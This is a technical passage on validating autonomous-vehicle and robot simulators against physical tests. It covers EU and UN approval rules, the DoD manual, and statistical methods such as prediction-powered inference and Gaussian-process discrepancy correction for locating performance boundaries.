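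The ladder has the same weakness. Oefinger and colleagues accept a correlation between simulated and real outcomes as the evidence for L4, and cite *WorldGym* as an example of how to measure it. A world model could meet that requirement and still be unfit for locating boundaries. *Compression Forcing* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which is that predicted success rates should match the real ones as well as preserve the ranking. As with Risk Estimation Fidelity, though, the rates can match even when the simulated and real failures differ. Boundary testing needs each generated run to succeed or fail as the real one would, which *No Free Checker* (2026) calls *outcome preservation*.

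The choice of systems also affects the correlation. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank a controller that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. A boundary search makes both more likely.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving programs in CARLA on a road that two parked cars narrowed in 12 steps, from passable to fully closed. Two of the programs, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, had similar average scores (64.3 and 62.7), but in the 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, TFv6 stopped every time and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars every time. To locate the boundary where a program's behaviour changes, the team needed repeated runs and gaps of known width, which their software built to within 5 millimetres.

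Bulat and colleagues think simulators based on neural rendering require too much computation for large numbers of repeated runs, and they describe certifying the simulators' geometry as an open problem. Geometry is at least as hard to certify when a network generates the whole scene. An engineer can request a 2-metre gap, but the generated images may show a gap of 1.9 or 2.1 metres, or one whose size changes as the car approaches.

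A hybrid design avoids part of this difficulty. In the driving simulator OmniDreams, described in the same survey of video models, a neural network generates the sensor data while separate software handles traffic and physics. Engineers can measure gaps and detect collisions in the physics software, as they do in CARLA. They still have to check that the generated images show each object where the physics software has put it.

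## What regulators and standards require of simulators

An outside body often has to accept the results of a company's simulator. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding rules for fully automated vehicles. Before a vehicle type can enter service, a national *type-approval authority* must examine and certify its driving system.

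The United Nations has agreed global rules for driverless vehicles, but they had not taken effect by early December 2026. The US Department of Defense (DoD) manual described earlier governs the department's own test programmes. NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's in-house standard for models and simulations, covers how engineers report a simulation's credibility to the people who rely on it. It sets no single accuracy figure for all models. Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers, and its 2026 programme includes virtual testing of crash avoidance. A poor rating can reduce a manufacturer's sales, but it doesn't keep a car off the road.

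### One approval, from simulation plan to test track

A company that wants EU approval for a driverless shuttle serving part of a city first needs a certificate for its *safety management system*, the processes by which it manages safety from design to scrapping. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The company then declares the shuttle's *operational design domain*, the speeds, roads and weather it designed the shuttle for. It also analyses the hazards and chooses scenarios and tools for testing them.

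If the company wants to use simulation as evidence, it has to write a "simulation handbook" that explains the simulator's purpose, the assumptions behind its models and where those models stop working. The company lists the scenarios it will use for validation and justifies the difference it will tolerate between simulated and physical results. It then checks the code, identifies the inputs that affect the results most, and compares the simulator with the real world. This process establishes an "envelope" within which the simulator can support the approval, much like the validated domain described earlier.

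The company also has to estimate the uncertainty in its simulated results and allow for it with safety margins, like the ε in conformance theory.

The authority assesses this documentation and can choose to run physical tests of the assembled simulator. Physical tests of the vehicle itself are compulsory. The regulation allows simulation as supporting evidence, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, but not as a replacement for these tests.

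The company declares the system's limits, and the authority then chooses combinations of speed, target and road curvature within them. The authority must carry out or witness at least a minimum set of tests, except those that don't apply to the vehicle. The shuttle must avoid a stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the tests must include some collisions the shuttle can avoid and some it can't. These physical tests therefore fall on both sides of a performance boundary, although the regulation's criteria, not a simulator, determine how critical each cut-in is.

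These tests could catch the error in the braking example. Suppose the company trusts the simulated boundary of 73 km/h and declares a maximum speed of 70 km/h, up to which the shuttle must avoid stationary obstacles. In simulation it stops 2 metres short, but on the track it hits the target at about 31 km/h. The test site's friction must also match the declared operating conditions, so an unusually grippy track wouldn't be acceptable.

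The tests might still miss a camera that fails in low sun. The regulation mentions "low sunlight glaring cameras" in its definition of critical scenarios, which gives assessors a reason to ask about it. It also requires tests in different environmental conditions, but for untested conditions the company only has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. If every braking test takes place around midday, the company's evidence that the vehicle brakes safely at sunset could come from a simulator that doesn't model the sun.

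After approval, the company must report serious accidents without delay and show every year that the shuttle's performance in service is consistent with the assessment made before its launch. A false pass may be discovered at this stage, when the shuttle is already carrying passengers.

### What the EU credibility assessment leaves open

The regulation covers most of the validation steps described earlier, and some of its requirements are demanding. For example, a company that uses models with random elements has to measure how much their results vary and be able to replay a run exactly. The replay requirement would be hard to meet with the CARLA set-ups that gave unstable verdicts. The company also has to estimate the uncertainty caused by its modelling assumptions, where possible by comparing different kinds of model. The experiments with several simulators showed that such comparisons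 can establish a minimum for the error but not a maximum.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the simulator. The company defines its own metrics and thresholds, then has to show through validation that the simulator meets them. The suggested metrics include detection rates, positions, speeds and when braking starts, but not the false clearance risk.

The credibility rules also do not require the company to keep calibration and validation data separate. The company has to document both, so an assessor could notice an overlap and object. The DoD manual, by contrast, forbids overlap.

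The company can choose whether to validate individual parts, larger groups of parts or the integrated system. An authority could still insist on a test of the whole simulator, because another provision requires the company to show how the toolchain's outcomes correlate with physical tests. Some models need a full credibility assessment and others need none, depending on how much they influence the driving system and how badly an error could hurt someone. For models between these extremes, the assessor decides how much scrutiny is needed.

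The company must choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No finite set of tests can guarantee that, for the same reason that no finite set of measurements can guarantee ε. In practice, the authority has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. It has less freedom in judging the simulation team's competence, because the regulation forbids it to substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's.

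Because of these gaps, a simulator can have a complete handbook and still be inaccurate. An assessor can learn from the handbook what the company compared and what it assumed, which is useful, but the comparison may not have covered the conditions that matter.

The rules on credibility do not mention algorithms that search for performance boundaries. The closest requirement is that the company explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic. A search algorithm would suit this task well if it looked for physically impossible behaviour instead of collisions. It could find some simulator artefacts before they distort a safety test, but not a variable that the simulator leaves out, such as the sun.

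When the company changes the simulator, it must record the changes and keep every version that produced data for certification. It may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. Changes to the vehicle's sensors require further assessment by the authority, but the credibility rules don't specify which comparisons to repeat when the driving software changes.

The regulation also applies the EU's general *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, which require a "structure model" and "load assumptions", terms better suited to a physical part such as a seat anchorage than to a neural network. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published non-binding guidance on the 2022 regulation.

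In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules without changing the credibility assessment. It prepares for mass production of cars that park themselves, which had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The new tests are much more specific. Testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect behind a curve and near the top and bottom of ramps. They also use objects that are hard for sensors to detect, such as ones with low contrast against the background. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Detailed tests are probably easier to write for automated parking than for a city shuttle, since the cars stay in parking areas and drive at no more than 30 km/h.

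### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations consist of two sets of rules with different legal routes.

The first is a draft UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes a regulation after six months unless more than a fifth of members object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

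The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that after a vote, each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it can't do so gives written notice. The UN vote therefore doesn't by itself bind an American manufacturer.

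Both drafts rely more on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe for its stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes validation under the draft technical regulation as a combination of track tests, real-world tests and simulation. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

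The UN Regulation's physical check may be weaker than the EU regulation's. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the UN Regulation's *confirmatory tests*, which assessors use to check the manufacturer's evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, assessors could run these tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope. Rerunning a scenario in the manufacturer's simulator can expose a misreported result, but it will also repeat any error that caused a false pass, so assessors need a physical test to check the simulator itself.

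The engineering association SAE proposed letting assessors identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help when parameter ranges are too narrow, but only if the assessor thinks of the missing condition. The UN's guidance on interpreting both sets of rules was unfinished in late 2026. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

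GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, at a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft UN rules but with more detailed provisions. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

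### The requirements compared

The table compares the EU and UN rules for road vehicles with the DoD manual. The UN column includes proposed provisions and explanations, marked as such.

| | EU regulation | UN rules | DoD manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Binding law | Regulation not yet in force; technical regulation needs national action | Rules for the department's own test programmes |
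| **Who accepts the simulator** | Type-approval authority | Assessor, as part of reviewing the manufacturer's evidence | Organisations responsible for testing |
| **Comparison with physical tests** | Manufacturer compares simulator with physical tests; authority runs or witnesses vehicle tests | Physical tests and simulation both contribute; confirmatory tests could be virtual (proposed) | Live data, separate from calibration data |
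| **Numerical tolerance** | Manufacturer sets and justifies its own | Emphasis on the safety case over fixed criteria | Each programme sets criteria in advance |
| **Validated domain** | Assessment must define an envelope | Manufacturer documents scope and limitations (proposed) | Plan states which conditions the tests vary and which important ones they omit |
| **After a change** | Manufacturer documents simulator changes; earlier results may carry over | Safety management covers the vehicle's whole life | Accreditation applies to a specific purpose, so a new purpose needs a new decision |
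| **Choice of scenarios** | Authority chooses physical test parameters; credibility rules don't cover automated search | Assessor draws on the safety case and system description (proposed explanation) | Validation plan names the conditions to vary |

Of the three, the DoD manual is the strictest about validation data, while the EU regulation gives an outside authority more control over the final vehicle tests. A weak simulator could therefore pass the EU's document review but still be contradicted by the track tests, if the authority happens to test conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

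### Fixed tolerances or flexible criteria

The EU regulation justifies its flexible approach by the wide variety of driving systems and simulators. The braking example supports this, since a legal limit of 1.4 metres on the margin error would be reasonable for finding the boundary by speed but far too loose for finding it by road gradient. The same limit would be meaningless for a lidar model, whose errors are in the number and strength of the returned points.

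However, flexible criteria are harder to enforce. If an authority suspects that a company chose the metric that makes its simulator look best, the authority has no number in law to hold the company to.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) raised a similar objection in its comments on the UN's draft technical regulation. Under the draft, a driving system should be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports supports this standard but argues that regulators also need objective criteria for measuring it. It is particularly concerned about the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly intervenes after deployment. It warns that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent assessment. That risk is smaller in the EU, where an authority examines the vehicle before deployment, but it still applies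 to the parts of the credibility assessment that an authority checks only on paper.

Experts have not yet agreed on what fixed limits would look like. The French summary of a May 2026 UN workshop on virtual testing in vehicle regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the subjects that still needed agreement. A universal limit set now would probably be easy to enforce but poorly matched to many tests.

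Regulators could instead fix the procedure and let the tolerance depend on the test. The company would submit its tolerance, with reasons, before collecting validation data. After the authority chose its physical tests, the company would also submit the simulator's prediction for each one before it was run. The EU regulation doesn't require such predictions, but EU authorities already choose the tests, so adding them would take little extra work. Each run would then check the simulator as well as the vehicle. For the shuttle, the company would have predicted a 2-metre margin at 70 km/h, and the collision on the track would have shown that the simulator was wrong.

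Even this procedure would provide limited evidence. If the authority drew 30 simulated passes at random and all also passed on the track, the false clearance risk could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence.

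## Using a few physical tests to correct simulated results

Suppose a team has run 10,000 random simulations of a driverless car, and the car failed in 4% of them. The team can afford 100 physical tests, so it has to decide which scenarios to test and then how to use the results to correct the simulated ones.

### Dividing the physical tests

Simulated failures need the fewest physical tests, because a false alarm mainly wastes engineers' time. Engineers can usually decide whether to fix each kind of failure after repeating it a few times in physical tests.

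Tests near the simulated boundary show how far the real boundary is from it. As in validation, testers should cover a band on both sides of the simulated boundary and repeat each test. They should record the safety margin as well as the verdict. If the car stops 1 metre from an obstacle when the simulation predicted 4 metres, the verdicts agree, but the margin has a discrepancy of −3 metres.

False passes are harder to find. If the team doesn't know where to look, it has to choose simulated passes at random. Suppose a hidden failure region covers 1% of the test space and every physical test inside it fails. The probability that 100 random tests all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The team would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The 24 runs allowed at Keyport would have had a 79% chance of missing such a region.

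Spacing tests evenly can improve the odds of hitting a region when there are few parameters. With two parameters, a 10-by-10 grid of tests always hits a square region that covers 1% of the space and lines up with the grid. It can still miss a long, thin region of the same area.

The best split depends on what the team wants to learn. To estimate an overall failure rate, the standard rule in stratified sampling is to allocate tests to each group in proportion to its share of scenarios multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. If 60% of simulated failures are real and 1% of simulated passes are false, 17 of 100 tests go to simulated failures and 83 to passes. Passes get most of the tests because they make up 96% of the scenarios.

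A team that also wants to locate the boundary might start with 15 simulated failures, 35 scenarios near the boundary and 50 random passes. The 50 random passes would miss the 1% region 61% of the time, and the team should report that figure with its results.

Some methods pick the whole set of tests in advance. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses surrogate models of vehicle behaviour to choose a small set of scenarios that represents the rest, and derives an upper limit on the resulting error. The limit depends on assumptions about the surrogates, so it may not hold for a car that fails in a way none of the surrogates does.

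### Correcting the average failure rate

To correct the simulated failure rate, the team draws 100 scenarios at random and runs each one both in simulation and with the real vehicle. Counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, it calculates

real failure rate ≈ simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose the vehicle fails 4 of the 100 paired tests in simulation and 5 in the physical runs. The average difference is 1 percentage point, so the estimated failure rate is 4% + 1% = 5%. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robot arms, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a similar procedure for delicate manipulation tasks.

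The precision of the estimate depends on whether the simulator and the vehicle fail in the same scenarios. The table compares the two extremes. The standard error is the typical size of the random error, in percentage points.

| | Four failures coincide | No failures coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vehicle fails | 1 test | 5 tests |
| Only the simulator fails | 0 tests | 4 tests |
| Estimated failure rate | 5% | 5% |
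| Standard error of the paired estimate | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error from physical tests alone | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Badithela and colleagues state that pairing simulated and physical tests helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. When simulated and real failures occur in the same scenarios, the simulator predicts most of the variation between scenarios, and the physical tests only have to measure the rest. Otherwise, the simulated results add noise, and the team would do better to ignore them.

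The team can avoid the loss by giving the simulator a weight, β:

estimate = F + β × (S_all − S_pairs)

Here F is the vehicle's failure rate in the paired tests, S_pairs is the simulator's rate in the same tests, and S_all is its rate in the 10,000 separate simulations. With β = 1, this is the paired estimate above. With β = 0, it uses physical tests alone. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the weight that minimises the random error:

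β = k/(k + n) × Cov(S, F)/Var(S)

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of separate simulations, and the covariance measures how far simulated and real results vary together. In the example, the best weight is 0.98 if the four failures coincide, which keeps the standard error at 1.0. If none coincide, it is close to zero, and the standard error is 2.2, the same as for physical tests alone. The estimate stays at 5% in both cases because S_all and S_pairs are both 4%.

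With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. This is never larger than the variance from physical tests alone. It also shows the limit of extra simulation. In the example with coinciding failures, even an unlimited number of simulations would leave the standard error at about 1.0, because the 100 physical tests determine the rest.

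In practice, the team has to estimate the best weight from the same few pairs, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed results, the weighted estimate beats physical tests alone only if the correlation is stronger than 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 for 100 pairs. Pass-or-fail results aren't normally distributed, so this threshold is only a rough guide. The correlation is 0.89 when the failures coincide and −0.05 when they don't.

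The standard error of 1.0 is also less reliable than it appears, because it depends on a single test in which only the vehicle failed. With one such test in 100, the exact 95% interval for how often this happens is 0.03% to 5.4%, so the vehicle's failure rate could be above 9%. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples. When they tried the *Sim2Val* approach with one simulator in place of reality, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

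### How many physical tests pairing saves

Experiments with real vehicles and robots show how strongly the savings depend on correlation:

| System and measurement | Correlation | Physical tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle (Luo) | 0.995 | 138 pairs match 807 physical tests |
| Robot arm trained on one object, task score (Badithela) | 0.72 | Over 25% |
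| Robot arm with a general-purpose model, four starting positions (Badithela) | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo) | 0.07 | None |
| Same arm and model, three starting positions (Badithela) | −0.05 | None |

The car is a favourable case because its simulator reconstructed recorded drives and the same driving software controlled the car in both settings. The correlation would probably be lower for new software that took the car away from its recorded path. The result also concerns an average distance of about 10 metres, which is far from a collision.

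For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation with the real error from 0.07 to 0.62. They say that achieving the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this leaves out the 50 pairs of real and simulated tests used for training. With those included, the method needed 195 pairs to match the precision of 200 physical tests alone.

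The robot arm's two results with the general-purpose model came from the same simulator. Leaving out one difficult starting position removed the correlation, because the arm did well from the other three and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences among them. A correlation measured across a whole test space, like agreement between simulators, may not hold near a boundary.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, instead use a bank of simulators to decide how much each physical test should count, giving more weight to tests for which the bank makes a confident prediction. They prove that this beats a plain average of the physical results only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. For a robot arm moving a bucket, most of their banks improved on the plain average, but a deliberately skewed bank did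 not. They have no guarantee yet of how closely the practical version approaches the ideal one.

Even a precise estimate may not be enough to approve a system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows that the number of real tests needed roughly quadruples when the *slack*, the distance between a system's true average and the permitted limit, is halved. Many safe systems are therefore too close to the limit to certify with a realistic number of tests.

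### Why a correct average can hide a wrong boundary

Like Risk Estimation Fidelity, the paired estimate concerns only how often the car fails, not where. In the example where no failures coincide, the 5% estimate may be exactly right even though all four simulated failures are false alarms and the simulator missed all five real ones.

The paired estimate relies on random sampling to represent untested scenarios. If all 100 pairs miss the hidden 1% region, the correction does not include that region's failures, and only the width of the confidence interval accounts for them.

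For the same reason, the team can't simply add its boundary tests to the random pairs, because it chose those tests for being close to failure. It can include them through *importance sampling*, which reduces each scenario's weight in proportion to how much the team oversampled it. A scenario ten times as likely to appear in the tests as in normal driving counts for a tenth as much. This works only if the test procedure could have selected any scenario that matters, because weighting can't correct for scenarios that the procedure would never sample.

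Some search methods estimate the failure rate while searching for failures. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, report that their method at Waymo found ten times as many problems as random sampling, and that the variance of its rate estimate was 15 times smaller. Both results are useful, but they don't show where the boundary between success and failure lies.

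### Learning the discrepancy

To correct the boundary, the team needs the discrepancy at each scenario, which it can predict from a few physical tests. A Gaussian process, which the early version of RAPT used, suits this task because it also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The team adds the predicted discrepancy to the simulated margin to get a corrected margin, and the corrected boundary is where the corrected margin is zero.

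In the braking example, suppose the team runs physical tests at 10, 14 and 18 m/s with a soft obstacle. The real margins are 2.9, 4.6 and 6.5 metres smaller than the simulated ones. Even linear interpolation between the last two discrepancies moves the boundary from 20.2 m/s to the correct value, 17.7 m/s. Three tests are enough because the discrepancy changes smoothly with speed.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar discrepancies, so it smooths over any sudden jump. Far from any physical test, a typical Gaussian process predicts a discrepancy of zero with a wide uncertainty range. A team that uses only this prediction is trusting the uncorrected simulator, so it should use the pessimistic end of the range. Even the range doesn't account for a variable missing from the test space, such as the sun's angle.

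The 2024 study by Parashar and colleagues, described earlier for its robot arm and small racing car, showed how much a few hardware runs can add. The team first simulated 900 evenly spaced scenarios at each of several noise levels to find failures. For the first hardware runs, it chose scenarios that had passed in simulation and would take the system through much of its range of movement. It then fitted a Gaussian process to both the simulated failures and the hardware results. The team chose the remaining runs one at a time, each as far as possible from earlier runs among the scenarios where the model predicted success.

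After 20 hardware runs with the arm, the model predicted eight of the nine failures (89%) in a separate set of 20 random tests, up from 11% with simulation alone. With so few failures, the 95% interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. After 30 runs with the car, the model predicted all the failures, up from 36%. The hardware runs revealed the limits of the arm's reach and the car's tendency to slip at high speed, which the simulators lacked.

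This method is good at finding false passes but does little about false alarms, because the team made no hardware runs in scenarios that had failed in simulation. For the arm, the share of successful runs that the model predicted correctly fell from 91% to 82%. Both test spaces also had only two parameters, which 20 or 30 runs can cover fairly well.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that work, uses neural networks to handle more parameters. Its method predicts how badly the real system will fail near each scenario, and adjusts the prediction using simulated results and a weight like the one in *Sim2Val*. It also favours scenarios unlike those already tested. The paper reports that the method found up to twice as many failures as competing methods did with the same number of tests.

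The gain was smaller in some experiments. On a four-legged robot with 30 tests, about 60% of the new method's tests were failures, compared with 50% for the Waymo method. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which made up about 20% of the new method's tests and none of the Waymo method's. The experiment had only two repeats.

In an experiment on real street images paired with synthetic copies, the full method found moderate failures in 24% of its tests. Versions that did not favour unfamiliar scenarios found them in 30% to 32%, but those failures were less varied. For mapping boundaries, the added variety is probably worth finding fewer failures. Simulation helped in this experiment, but it added little in a driving experiment where its correlation with the target system was only about 0.15 in the failure regions.

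### Combining tests of separate components

Sometimes a team can test each component but not the complete system. For example, it might separately test a camera, the driving software that receives the camera's output, and the brakes that receive the software's commands. Reeb and colleagues developed a way to calculate an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate from such component tests.

The calculation starts with a limit on how much the camera's real inputs can differ from the simulated ones, measured as a distance between two probability distributions. It then weights the camera's real test results to make the camera's output differ as much as possible from the simulated output, while keeping the inputs within the limit. This largest difference becomes the input limit for the software, and the calculation repeats the process for the software and then the brakes. Finally, it finds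 the highest failure rate consistent with the final limit.

Reeb and colleagues tried the method on eight mathematical benchmark problems, each with a true failure rate of 1%. The average upper limits on that rate ranged from 1.1% to 93%, and most were above 10%. The limit was too low in only two of 160 runs. With inaccurate models and unrepresentative inputs, a standard confidence limit based on simulation alone was too low in 67.5% of runs. The new method is much safer, but a limit of 15% is useless for approving a car. Reeb and colleagues suggest using the method as a check before expensive physical tests, or when only one component changes.

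The proof requires each component to be tested on every input it will receive in the complete system. The separate tests of Ariane 5's inertial units would not have met this condition. For components with random behaviour, the team must also know the distribution of outputs for each tested input. The published method doesn't handle feedback, so it can't yet represent a car whose braking changes what its camera records next.

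### Checking simulated failures against recorded data

Recorded drives can provide real-world evidence without a new physical test. If an object detector misses a pedestrian in simulation, engineers can look for similar moments in recorded data and run the detector on the real images. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to automate this search. An engineer describes the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and an algorithm checks whether the labels on each recorded image fit the description.

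The team tested the search on 700 images from Boston and five scenarios, and compared the results with those of three people who searched by hand. The algorithm found every image that all three people had selected and some they had missed, including two in which the recording car was driving against traffic. For a scenario with a pedestrian at an intersection, eight of the 58 images it returned were wrong because of inaccurate labels. The experiment measured only how well the search worked, and the team did not check whether any simulated failures recurred in the images.

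The search can match only what the labels describe, which in this experiment was each object's position, direction and type. A simulated failure in low sun could therefore match an image taken at noon, and a correct detection in that image would not show that the failure was a false alarm. The method also handles single moments rather than sequences, so it can test a detector but cannot show whether the car would brake in time.

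Neither the people nor the algorithm found a match in the recordings for the fifth scenario, in which a car cuts in from the right. The recordings therefore contain no evidence about a simulated failure there, so the scenario is a good candidate for one of the team's physical tests.
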